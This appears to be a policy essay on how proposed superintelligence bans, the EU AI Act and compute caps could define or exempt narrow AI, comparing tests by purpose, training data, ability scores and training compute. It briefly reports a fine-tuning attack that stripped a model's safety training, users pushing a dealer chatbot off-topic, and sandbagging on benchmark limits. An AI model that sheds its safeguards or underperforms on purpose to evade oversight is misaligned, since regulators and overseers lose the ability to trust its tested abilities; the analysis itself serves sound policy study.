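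A test based on training data is harder to pass just by labeling a system. Google DeepMind's forecasting model GraphCast would pass. It was trained on about four decades of weather records and can only turn recent weather into a forecast. For the medical assistant, the result depends on which training counts. The company behind it fine-tuned it on medical examples, but the original model learned from an enormous range of text. The assistant would be exempt if a court counted only the fine-tuning, but not if it counted all the training. Counting all the training would also deny the exemption to almost every medical system that can hold a conversation, because such systems usually learn to converse from general text.

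Defining the exemption by training task would be worse, because language models spend most of their training on a single task, predicting the next piece of text. Read literally, an exemption for systems trained on one task would permit nearly all of them.

Inspectors can, however, check training data before a run begins. Under the MIRI draft, developers planning a run above a certain size must give the technical body access to all their code and data, so inspectors would easily see if a supposedly medical project had collected much of the internet. They would also need to ask which model the project started from. In 2024 researchers at the self-driving company Waymo described EMMA, an experimental driving model built on Google's general-purpose Gemini. An exception for "self-driving vehicles" could cover training a model like EMMA, although most of its knowledge came from outside driving.

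If the exemption depends on what a system can do, the medical assistant does not qualify. A doctor can ask it to write a program or draft a contract, and it may do either competently. The company could train it to refuse anything outside medicine, but refusals are often easy to remove. In 2023 a team led by researchers at Princeton overcame the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples for less than 20 cents. A drafter could address this problem by borrowing the phrase "can easily be modified" from the September summary by Sanders and Casar.

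An ability test is the hardest of the three to evade, but it would take the assistant away from hospitals that use it only for medicine. It also can't be run until the system has been trained. Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer to limit training by what the finished system can do, but nobody can confidently predict this beforehand, so they limit the amount of computation instead.

### Narrow tasks in the EU AI Act

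The AI Act has an exemption for narrow systems, but from regulation rather than a ban. It treats AI as high-risk when used for the sensitive purposes listed in its Annex III, such as selecting job applicants and examining visa applications. High-risk systems are legal but must meet requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight. Under Article 6(3), set out in the European Commission's *Article 6*, a listed system is not high-risk if, among other possibilities, its developer intends it "to perform a narrow procedural task". However narrow its task, a listed system is always high-risk if it profiles people, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate qualities such as their reliability, health or performance at work.

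The Act is in force, but an amendment in July postponed the duties for these uses until 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). These duties have no enforcement record yet, so the best guide to the meaning of "narrow procedural task" is the Commission's draft guidance, which is not binding.

The European Commission reads the phrase "narrow procedural task" strictly. It counts a system that sorts school applications by year group, but not one that ranks them, because ranking involves a judgement that may affect the result. For the same reason, it does not count a system that marks documents in a visa file as "useful" or "less useful".

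The phrase "narrow procedural task" would protect very little of the AI that campaigners promise to keep if it were copied directly into a superintelligence ban. Reading a chest X-ray and choosing which of a thousand molecules to test both require judgement, so neither would count as procedural. A drafter would have to drop "procedural", exempt any narrow task in a permitted field, and add an exception that serves the same purpose as the profiling rule. For example, the clause might exempt a system intended for a narrow medical task unless it could also write software or carry out AI research.

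The medical assistant would lose that exemption because it can write software. But whether a system was exempt would then depend almost entirely on the exception, which is a test of ability. That test would also be harder to apply than the European rule. The Commission tells providers to ask whether they intend a system to evaluate people, which they can normally answer from its specification. A medical product's specification may not mention an ability to program, so someone would have to test for it.

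The Commission's draft guidance treats AI components that together influence a decision in a high-risk use as one system, even if each part would be exempt on its own. This rule also covers agents that work through linked actions. A similar rule in a ban would stop a developer from calling each part of a general agent a narrow tool, though the European version depends on the developer's purpose in combining the parts.

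Developers also decide for themselves whether Article 6(3) applies. They must document their reasons and register the system in an EU database. The July amendment kept this duty but reduced the information required, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. Authorities can later reclassify the system and fine a developer who misclassified it to avoid the rules. Correcting mistakes later may be enough for a program that handles job applications, because an employer can reconsider an unfair rejection. Supporters of a superintelligence ban believe a single mistake could be permanent, so they could hardly rely on a fine afterwards.

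### Matching abilities to a permitted purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, takes a broader approach. It treats every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research and medicine.

Phosgene shows why the last condition matters. Armies used this gas to kill many thousands of people in the First World War, and manufacturers now use it to make plastics. A plastics company may hold phosgene, but only in amounts that fit its production. Inspectors can compare the two instead of relying on the company's word. For some of the most dangerous chemicals, such as the nerve agent sarin, the convention sets a fixed limit of one tonne per country.

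This approach also covers unlisted chemicals. In 2018 attackers in Salisbury used a Novichok nerve agent, which the convention's inspection lists did not yet include. It was still a chemical weapon because it had no permitted purpose.

A ban on superintelligence could use the same structure, allowing advanced AI only for permitted purposes and only if a system's abilities and scale were consistent with its purpose. For example, an inspector would ask why a medical assistant needed to be able to find flaws in banking software. The company would probably answer that it never wanted this ability, which came from the same general training that taught the model to understand patients.

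The company might also argue, with some evidence, that general models are better at medicine. In 2023 Microsoft researchers used careful prompting to get higher scores on medical exam questions from GPT-4, a general model, than Google had reported for Med-PaLM 2, a model tuned for medicine. If the most general model gives the best diagnoses, its abilities are arguably consistent with a medical purpose, and a matching rule could exempt the kind of system the ban is meant to stop. A regulator could require developers to use the least general system that does the job adequately, but patients might then get worse care.

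Limits on quantity are even harder to carry over to AI. An inspector may notice if a tonne of phosgene is stolen from a factory, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. Computer chips are a better equivalent because inspectors can count them. The MIRI draft requires states to declare large clusters of AI chips and let inspectors verify how they are used. A hospital group that used far more computing power than patient care seemed to require would at least have to answer questions.

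### Biological design models

Biological design models are a good reason to doubt the assumption behind all these exemptions, that a system confined to a harmless field is harmless. These models learn from DNA, RNA or protein sequences and can propose new ones. Researchers use them to look for medicines and predict the effects of mutations. Most of these models can't hold a conversation or write a program, so they are narrow in the ordinary sense.

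AI built for a single field can still do things with obvious potential for misuse. In September 2025 scientists at the Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, and Stanford University reported that they had used genome models called Evo to design complete viruses, 16 of which worked in the laboratory. These viruses infect only bacteria. The developers of a later model, Evo 2, left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data as a precaution, but other researchers found that further training could partly undo the effect of leaving them out.

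Two other assessments from autumn 2025 raised concerns. RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined 57 AI tools for biology and put 13 in their highest category of concern. A team led by Microsoft found that AI-redesigned versions of toxic proteins could get past the software that DNA suppliers used to screen orders. The suppliers improved the software, but it still missed a small proportion of them. None of this shows that a novice could make a pathogen with such a model. The Microsoft study was done entirely on computers, and turning a design into a weapon still takes laboratory skill, materials and time.

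A model of this kind could pass all three exemption tests if the permitted field were drug discovery, because its developer declares a medical purpose, it was trained only on biological data, and it can do nothing else. The MIRI draft would also encourage the research behind it. The paper uses the word "safe" when describing the exemptions, but Article VIII requires only that application-specific research not advance general cognitive capabilities. Article IV makes safety a condition when a developer asks for an exception to the limits on training.

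The US government once treated biology as a reason for more scrutiny. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report very large training runs to the government. It set the reporting threshold a thousand times lower for models trained "using primarily biological sequence data" than for other models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

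The order required reports but prohibited nothing. Its drafters used the training test, which had its usual weakness. A developer could mix enough ordinary text into the data to argue that the model was no longer "primarily" biological and that the higher threshold therefore applied, even though the model might have learned just as much biology.

### Leaving biological tools to weapons law

Someone drafting a ban could reply that biological design models are a matter for weapons and biosecurity law. A genome model might help a person cause an epidemic, but it has no plans of its own and can't improve itself or take control of a country. Scher and colleagues give this reply some support. They list new biological weapons among the dangers of increasingly capable tools, dangers they think humanity "can probably survive", and they treat the permanent loss of human control as separate and worse.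 But they add that halting AI development would also reduce misuse.

Accepting this reply would mean removing weapons design from the precursors in both national bills. This would change little in the UK draft, because a genome model that waits for a scientist's instructions probably doesn't work independently enough to count as a precursor. It would matter more in the American bill, which reportedly outlaws any system able to "uplift" the design of biological weapons. Uplift includes helping a person, so a laboratory could be breaking the law merely by possessing a genome model with that ability.

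The sponsors could object that a general agent might use a genome model as a tool, and that the pair would be more dangerous than either alone. That is a good reason to judge the combined system by everything it can do, as the Commission's guidance suggests for high-risk uses, but a weaker reason to ban the genome model when only scientists are using it.

A bigger difficulty is that existing weapons law mostly covers physical things. The UK's Biological Weapons Act 1974 prohibits developing or keeping biological agents and toxins of a type and in a quantity that have no peaceful justification, along with equipment designed to deliver them. Model weights are neither agents nor delivery equipment, so a developer who carelessly published a dangerous genome model, without meaning to arm anyone, would probably not break the Act. Exempting these models from a superintelligence ban therefore makes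 sense only if legislators also extend biosecurity law to cover them, perhaps starting with a reporting duty like the one in Biden's order.

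## Exempting AI that is not general

A law could permit any system with a narrow range of abilities, whatever its purpose, rather than listing permitted fields. GraphCast can only forecast the weather and a genome model can only handle genetic sequences, so both would stay legal. So would narrow systems in fields that legislators had not thought of. The medical assistant built on a general language model would not be allowed, because it can also write software. This approach would still permit a narrow model that designs dangerous viruses. But the main fear behind these proposals is a single system that can do almost everything people can, and a limit on generality addresses that fear better than a list of fields does.

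American legislators have already drafted a clause of this kind. A chatbot bill from the office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, exempts services that give only "contextualized replies" and cannot respond on topics "outside of a narrow specified purpose". An old-fashioned airline booking program would qualify, but many newer ones would not, because they run on general models that are instructed to stick to one subject but can still respond on others. In December 2023, for example, visitors to a Californian Chevrolet dealer's website got its sales chatbot, which ran on ChatGPT, to write computer code.

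A few questions about football may be enough to show whether a chatbot is narrow or general. A ban on superintelligence has to place much stronger systems on a scale from narrow to general, and counting the tasks a system can do won't produce such a scale. Chess could be one task or several, since playing an endgame and teaching a beginner take partly different skills. *AI Evaluation* (2014), a survey of how researchers test AI, distinguishes the tasks used to measure a system from the abilities needed to do them. Evaluators can see directly whether a program won a game, but they have to use its results on many tasks to infer whether it can plan, and a poor choice of tasks will make the inference wrong.

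### The European definition of a general-purpose model

The EU's AI Act defines a model as general-purpose if it "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", regardless of how its provider sells it. The Act doesn't specify how wide the range must be, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) added an "indicative criterion". A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video, according to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025). The Commission's working paper had set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), so fewer models meet the final criterion.

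The Commission uses training compute only as a rough proxy for generality and allows exceptions in both directions. The law firm Freshfields reported two of the Commission's examples of models that are too narrow to count as general-purpose, even if their training compute meets the criterion. One only transcribes speech, and the other only increases the resolution of images. The transcription model does generate text, but it just repeats what someone said and can't answer a question or draft a letter. Conversely, a model below the threshold may still count as general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide enough range of tasks.

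Real transcription models are not always so easy to classify. OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, transcribes speech and translates it into English, and can do little else. But OpenAI built Whisper's 2025 successors on GPT-4o, a general-purpose model. To classify them, an inspector would have to find out how many of GPT-4o's other abilities remained after the specialised training, and the Commission's criterion would not help with that.

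The European definition would cover far too many systems for a superintelligence ban. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train and could write passable essays and simple code. It was general, but nobody thinks it could have threatened a government. The EU can include such models because it mostly requires paperwork from providers, such as documenting how they trained the model. A ban needs a condition on how well the system performs as well as on generality, like the one in the US bill.

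### "A broad range of domains or tasks"

Under the September summary by Sanders and Casar, a system that merely matched "human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a broad range of domains or tasks would have been illegal. Most definitions of superintelligence require more than that. For example, the draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* reserves "artificial superintelligence" for AI that exceeds human level in most or all domains. It uses "artificial general intelligence" for AI that reaches human level at a wide variety of intellectual tasks, which the summary's definition also covers.

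Sanders has used the narrower meaning himself. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, he described superintelligence on the day of the announcement as "an artificial mind smarter than any human" that could operate beyond human control. The summary's breadth test required neither superhuman intelligence nor the ability to operate beyond human control. OpenAI released its Astra model the same day, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence (AGI). If Brockman was right, the summary's definition already covered a product that people could buy. That would be another reason, besides the precursor traits Schlangen cited, to think the bill would outlaw current models.

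Whether Brockman was right depends partly on which humans the law uses for comparison. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored in around the top 10% of candidates on a simulated bar exam, and it did well on many other exams. GPT-4 arguably already matched the performance of an average adult, who has never studied law or chemistry, across a broad range of tasks, but it fell far short of the best lawyer and the best chemist.

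The stricter wording that Stan reported in the introduced bill requires a system to beat people in most domains or tasks, but "most" has no clear meaning without a list of all the domains. Organic chemistry, for example, could count as its own domain or as part of science. A developer's lawyers could divide the fields in which the system does badly into enough separate domains to form a majority.

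An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would set up a federal testing programme. It also uses "most domains" to describe superintelligence, but adds that the AI can operate autonomously for long periods in open-ended environments and potentially modify itself to get around human control, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. A model that only answered questions, even if it answered every one as well as an expert, would fall outside that description. It would probably meet the breadth test in the Sanders–Casar bill if its answers were better than people's.

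The words "can easily be modified" widen the summary's test again, because they also cover what a new scaffold could add. In *Turing Police*, Pesce suggests that Gemma 4, a model whose weights Google publishes, might come close to a much more powerful model if someone gave it the right scaffold. Pesce expects that nearly every application of AI would then need vetting, which in many businesses could cost more than the AI saves. The suggestion about Gemma is speculative, but a developer who wanted to be sure of staying legal would have to consider scaffolds that nobody had written yet.

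Leaving the phrase out would be worse for the sponsors, since a company could remove one component before an inspection and put it back afterwards. A drafter could instead define "easily", perhaps by capping the cost of the modification or the amount of further training. Developers could then test their systems against a known limit, although they would still have to guess which modifications to try.

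### ControlAI's limit on general intelligence

The ControlAI plan aims to limit general intelligence itself. ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), submitted to the White House that March, restates the rule that AI "must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks". The response defines AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can do, but it doesn't define "general tasks".

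In an interview about the plan on the Future of Life Institute Podcast (*Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*), ControlAI's director, Andrea Miotti, described superintelligence in two ways. The first was AI that is smarter than humans "across a general range of tasks", and the second was AI smarter than any human, or than most humans combined. A system that did most office work better than the average employee, but worse than the best specialists, might meet the first description but would not meet the second.

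ControlAI proposes to measure general intelligence by two proxies, training compute and "general intelligence benchmarks", but does not name any benchmarks. In ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a similar proposal for other countries, an AI Safety Board would set the thresholds. Miotti said that no existing measure of intelligence could show GPT-4 to be as smart as two people or ten mice, and he compared this to the study of heat before anyone could measure temperature. He thought compute was the best proxy available but that policy should not depend on it alone.

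The plan puts the limit on general intelligence in its first phase, which governments are supposed to begin immediately, but leaves building a "metrology of intelligence", or science of measuring it, to the third and last phase.

Regulators could start with rough benchmarks and set cautious thresholds, as METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework* does. Under the framework, a developer regularly tests its most advanced models and adopts stricter safety measures if one exceeds a general capability threshold. METR deliberately sets the threshold scores low because simple benchmarks are "only an approximate proxy" for risky capabilities. A low threshold is reasonable when crossing it means taking more precautions, but it would criminalise many harmless models if the penalty were prison.

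Another of ControlAI's rules, which does not depend on measuring generality, would prohibit "unbounded" AI, meaning systems whose developers cannot make a strong case about what the system will and won't do. Miotti's examples of bounded systems were a cancer scanner trained only on medical images and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures. Miotti disagreed with the interviewer's suggestion that unbounded systems were simply general ones. He thought developers could in principle set bounds on a general system too, for example by showing that it had seen no chemistry in training and had not worked any out for itself.

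The plan has two ideas of a confined system. A model that could discuss everything except chemistry would be bounded with respect to chemical weapons, but it might still surpass people in general tasks. It would have to pass both tests. ControlAI's licensing scheme also addresses developers who relabel general models as specialised ones. Developers would declare the purposes and sectors of each application, which ControlAI says would stop a company from getting a dangerous general-purpose model approved by applying for only one narrow use.

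In June 2025 Apart Research, which organises short AI safety research contests, invited participants to red-team the plan, or search it for weaknesses. One entry, by Gideon Daniel Giftson T, reviewed all six of the plan's policies. According to its abstract in Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*, Giftson first corrected "vague definitions" and then found that the policies on AI capabilities "lack technical soundness". The entry was not a full legal analysis, but Miotti's remarks about the missing yardstick support the complaint.

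Giftson proposed a moratorium on general AI systems until the tools for analysing them catch up, which would make the definition of "general" even more important. The contest's reviewer also highlighted sandbagging, in which a system performs below its real ability during a test. A benchmark limit is especially vulnerable to this because a low score keeps the system legal.

### Scoring ten abilities

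*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed measure that could be used to judge whether an AI is general. It defines an AGI as an AI with at least the range and level of mental skills of a well-educated adult. To measure these skills, it adapts psychological tests designed for people. The tests follow Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which sorts human cognitive abilities into broad groups according to how people's results on different tests vary together.

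The score has ten parts worth ten percentage points each, and a system that gets all 100 is an AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the parts equally to favour breadth. They published scores for two OpenAI models:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
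| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately and fluently | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total score more than doubled in two years, and a law that set the limit at 50% would have permitted GPT-4 and banned GPT-5. But both models scored zero for storing memories. Neither could keep learning from its recent experience, as a new employee does in the first week of a job.

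Newer models would probably score higher, but nobody appears to have published their scores. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still used the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues had published 13 months earlier. It also pointed out that Hendrycks and colleagues had left out six physical or sensory abilities that are part of the underlying theory, including smell, touch and movement. A robot could therefore become much more dexterous without scoring higher.

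As a legal test, the score has two further weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks and let testers choose the best evaluations available, which makes it harder for a developer to train a system on the test questions. But two experts in a trial could use different questions and reach different totals. The scale also stops at the level of a well-educated adult, so the score can show that a system is general but not that it is superintelligent. A system that answers calculus questions perfectly gets ten points for mathematics, and so does one that could replace an entire university department.

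### A system that lacks one ability

Suppose a system gets full marks for nine abilities and 0.1 points out of 10 for storing long-term memories. Its total is 90.1%. Whether a law would ban it depends on the cut-off and on how the drafters combine the scores:

| The law bans a system if | This system's result | Status |
|---|---|---|
| its total is at least 95% | 90.1% | Legal |
| its total is at least 90% | 90.1% | Banned |
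| it gets at least half marks for every ability | 1% of the marks for memory | Legal |
| the geometric mean of its scores is at least 60% | 63% | Banned |

The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, each expressed as a fraction of its maximum. Here the product is 0.01, so the geometric mean is about 63%. It penalises uneven abilities more than an ordinary average does, but it can change sharply when one score is near zero. If the system lost its last 0.1 points, its geometric mean would drop from 63% to zero and the system would be legal.

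Researchers disagree about how to treat such uneven systems. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a coherence-based alternative to the ten-part score, which was published the same month. The choice matters to legislators because if a ban covers only systems that are competent in every ability, developers can easily avoid it by leaving one out.

Hearing would be the easiest ability to leave out. A system that could not process sound would lose ten points but could write software or plan a fraud just as well. It would not be narrow for lack of hearing, any more than a deaf person is a narrow thinker. Simply adding up the scores gives hearing and reasoning equal weight, which may be fair for a psychologist measuring breadth but makes little sense for preventing a catastrophe.

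The missing memory would matter more, since a system that forgets everything after each session would struggle to carry out a plan lasting months. But a developer could add a scaffold that writes notes to a file and reads them at the start of the next session. This isn't quite the same as learning, and the system might still fail some of the tests, though it might be good enough for a months-long project. If so, the summary's phrase "can easily be modified" would apply.

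A developer could also get the missing ability from a separate program. In a report for Oxford's former Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler described how flexible general intelligence could emerge from many AI services, some narrow and some broad. An exemption for narrow services would therefore need a rule on combinations, as a list of precursor skills does.

### How one training task produces many abilities

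A narrow training task can produce a very general system. Language models, for example, learn mostly by predicting the next word. Drafters therefore can't reliably avoid all this testing by looking at what developers train a system to do.

At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The developer's software then adjusts the model to make the token that actually comes next more likely. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, so a probability of one half gives a penalty of 1 bit and one in a thousand gives about 10 bits. The calculation is the same whether the text is a recipe or a physics paper.

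The knowledge needed to predict text well depends on the text. Predicting what follows an English sentence and the words "in French" requires translation. Predicting the end of a case report requires a diagnosis, and predicting the middle of a computer program requires some understanding of what the program is for. Training on enough varied text therefore rewards a model for acquiring many abilities, even though its task never changes. In 2019, OpenAI's researchers found that GPT-2 would attempt a summary if they put "TL;DR:" after an article, although they had never trained it specifically to summarise.

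The same training task can also produce a narrow system. The Evo genome models were trained to predict the next letter of a DNA sequence, and they can't translate French. How general a model becomes depends on the variety of its training data, its size and how long it is trained. Broad data alone is not enough, since a very small model trained on the whole internet would still write nonsense.

In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre notes that general-purpose systems can do many tasks they were not explicitly trained for and can learn new ones while in use. An inspector can therefore learn the task and the data from the developer's training plan, but can't reliably list the abilities that will result.

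### Systems that prove theorems

AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Such a system may produce output in only one field, but it may need very general reasoning to do so.

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in 2024, is close to the narrow end. It takes a mathematical statement written in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, and tries to prove it in Lean. People had to translate that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems into Lean by hand before DeepMind could test it on them. A year later, an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard on the new Olympiad problems by writing its proofs in English. OpenAI described it as a general-purpose reasoning model. If OpenAI had offered the model only through a website that accepted nothing but mathematical questions, it would have looked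 like a specialised product.

The Commission's definition would probably cover OpenAI's model but not AlphaProof. OpenAI's model is general-purpose even if people use it only for mathematics. AlphaProof's formal proofs are a kind of text, and Freshfields reports that the Commission regards the ability to generate language as a strong sign of generality. But because AlphaProof can write only formal proofs, it seems closer to the transcription model, which the Commission excludes.

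On the ten-part score, AlphaProof could get at most ten points for mathematics and ten for reasoning, plus perhaps a few for working memory and speed. That would put it near or below GPT-4, no matter how many famous problems its successors solved. It is harder to predict how the US bill would apply. Its definition refers to "domains or tasks", and mathematics is one domain that contains thousands of tasks. A prosecutor could argue that a system that beats people at most mathematical tasks meets the definition, while the developer would reply that the definition requires beating them at most tasks of every kind.

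A prover that outputs only mathematics can still be useful outside mathematics. Lean is a programming language as well as a language for proofs, and engineers use such tools to check that software does what its specification requires. If the prover shows that a program can violate its specification, it may have found a security flaw. Someone could also restate a problem in chip design or code-breaking as a theorem. A general language model could do this skilled work, and a scaffold could pass results between the model and the prover. The two programs together might be far more general than the prover alone.

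Some people think the prover alone would be nearly general. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* argues that general intelligence is essentially a single ability, which lets people model any mathematical object and simplify complex systems enough to reason about them. If this is right, a system that could do original work across all of mathematics would already have that ability and lack only knowledge of other subjects.

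The published scores count somewhat against this view, since GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories. AlphaProof also did well on Olympiad problems without being able to hold a conversation. Neither result is conclusive, because the mathematics in the ten-part score stops at calculus and the Olympiad is a contest for schoolchildren. Original research may depend more on general reasoning.

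A drafter who wanted to keep theorem provers legal could exempt systems that accept only formal statements and return only formal proofs. An inspector could check this fairly easily, provided the rule also covered the underlying model. Otherwise a developer could hide a general model behind a Lean interface. The exemption would permit AlphaProof but not systems that explain their proofs in English, which many mathematicians would prefer.

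## Exempting AI trained below a compute limit

A training plan shows roughly how many arithmetic operations the training will take, but not how general the model will become. Several proposals therefore set a limit on the number of operations and leave AI trained below it legal, or at least less regulated. Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* made such a limit its main provision as early as 2023.

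MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the appeal of limiting compute rather than ability. Inspectors could apply a limit on ability only after training, when a dangerous system might already exist. But a developer can estimate compute in advance, inspectors who monitor the chips can check it, and it rises with the cost of the project. A developer is also less likely to cross a numerical limit by accident, and a number leaves less room for disputes over wording. Scher and colleagues compare their limits to a 1974 treaty that capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

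*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, which polled 166 experts in 2024, found broad support for using several types of threshold but disagreement over how much weight to give training compute.

### Estimating training compute

A language model's training compute, counted in operations, is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens, where parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. For each token, a computer does about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, to process the token, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

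Meta released two sizes of its Llama 3 model in April 2024 and trained both on about 15 trillion tokens:

- 8 billion parameters: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 7 × 10^23 FLOP
- 70 billion parameters: 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 6 × 10^24 FLOP

Some models use only part of the network for each token, and the formula counts only the parameters in that part. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the 3 × 10^24 that Scher and colleagues report.

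After training, an inspector can check the estimate by multiplying the number of chips by their running time and sustained speed. A developer might try to lower the count by using less precise arithmetic, in which each operation does less work. The MIRI draft prevents this by counting either the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so an 8-bit operation counts as one operation rather than half.

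### The limits in each text

The proposals measure compute in the same unit but set different limits. The comparison below also includes the EU's AI Act and SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, although neither law bans a model because of its size.

| Text | Threshold | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft agreement | 10^22 FLOP | Inspectors must approve the run and may monitor it |
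| MIRI draft agreement | 10^23 FLOP of further training | Prohibited |
| MIRI draft agreement | 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Aguirre proposal | 10^25 FLOP, or 10^18 FLOP per second in use | Developer must report it |
| Aguirre proposal | 10^27 FLOP, or 10^20 FLOP per second in use | Prohibited |
| ControlAI's regulator brief | 10^25 FLOP | Developer needs a training licence |
| ControlAI's regulator brief | 10^17 FLOP per second | Data centre needs a compute licence |
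| US bill | 10^25 FLOP | Paused until safety rules exist |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Law presumes "systemic risk" and adds safety duties |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Developer must meet transparency and incident-reporting duties |
| UK bill | None | No compute limit applies |

MIRI's and Aguirre's prohibition thresholds differ by a factor of 1,000, partly because their aims differ. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) uses the cap to stop a runaway to superintelligence. He concedes that a compute limit is unlikely to prevent dangerously disruptive general AI unless it is quite low, so below the cap he relies on liability and safety regulation.

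MIRI deliberately set its limit below the level of the leading models of 2025, at a point where a training run would cost about a million dollars. Its team says nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take, and compares the situation to driving towards a cliff in fog. The team calls even 10^24 "a gamble". *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same three limits and describes many of its numbers as best guesses.

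Those two treaties treat runs between 10^22 and 10^24 differently. The MIRI draft requires written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the training site. The other treaty lets a developer proceed if the international agency has not replied within 30 days, though the agency can extend that deadline. The second procedure would be much easier for a weather service with a medium-sized model.

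The proposals also differ in what a developer gains by staying below a limit. Under the MIRI draft, a training run of less than 10^22 FLOP needs no approval or oversight. Under ControlAI's brief *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a developer below 10^25 FLOP doesn't need a training licence, but the prohibitions on superintelligence and on AI that improves other AI still apply. Aguirre would exempt developers from strict liability (liability without proof of fault) if their systems were at or below a tenth of both caps. They would only have to supply credible estimates of training compute and maximum running speed.

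### Real models on the scale

The next table assumes that each model's developer wanted to train it after the rules took effect and that officials granted no exceptions. The figures for GPT-4 and xAI's Grok 4 are third-party estimates because their developers did not publish the amounts.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | MIRI draft | US pause | Aguirre cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 (protein shapes) | Below 10^22 | No approval needed | Not paused | Legal |
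| GraphCast (weather) | About 1–2 × 10^22 | Probably needs approval | Not paused | Legal |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 7 × 10^23 | Needs approval | Not paused | Legal |
| ESM3, largest version (proteins) | 1.1 × 10^24 | Banned | Not paused | Legal |
| Evo 2, largest version (genomes) | 2 × 10^24 | Banned | Not paused | Legal |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10^24 | Banned | Not paused | Legal |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10^24 | Banned | Not paused | Legal |
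| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 6 × 10^24 | Banned | Not paused | Legal |
| GPT-4 | About 2 × 10^25 | Banned | Paused | Legal |
| Grok 4 | About 5 × 10^26 | Banned | Paused | Legal |

No text in the table would restrict AlphaFold because of its training compute. Aguirre estimates that compute at about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's, or roughly 2 × 10^20 FLOP. Google DeepMind reported training AlphaFold 2 for about 11 days on 128 processor cores, which suggests a higher figure, but even at full speed those cores could not have reached 10^22 FLOP.

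The MIRI draft would prohibit training two larger biological models, ESM3 and the largest version of Evo 2, without an exception. ESM3, which the American company EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, generates new proteins. The largest Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, so the formula gives about 2 × 10^24. Yet the draft would let inspectors approve the smaller Llama 3, which can hold a conversation and write software. If the purpose is to stop general AI, the draft should not restrict these biological models more than Llama 3.

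The developers could ask for an exception for "medical technology", or for activities that the Director-General considers safe. Article IV prohibits a training run that might be necessary for the drug discovery research that Article VIII encourages. EvolutionaryScale might find it simpler to train on slightly less data, since ESM3 exceeded the limit by less than 10%. Developers of general models could do the same, so many runs would probably end just below 10^24.

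The MIRI draft would let the public keep using existing models, including those trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimated that developers had trained between 50 and 100 such models by mid-2025. According to MIRI's summary, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP as of 2025, the first being GPT-4.

The limit of 10^27 that Aguirre chose in March 2025 was higher than the training compute of any model at the time. The leading companies seldom publish figures for their newest systems, so outsiders can't easily tell whether one has since passed the limit, though an inspector with access to the company's records could.

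### Better algorithms

A fixed limit permits stronger models each year, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, after about 2.1 years, a training run at the limit would match what ten times as much compute achieved when the limit was set.

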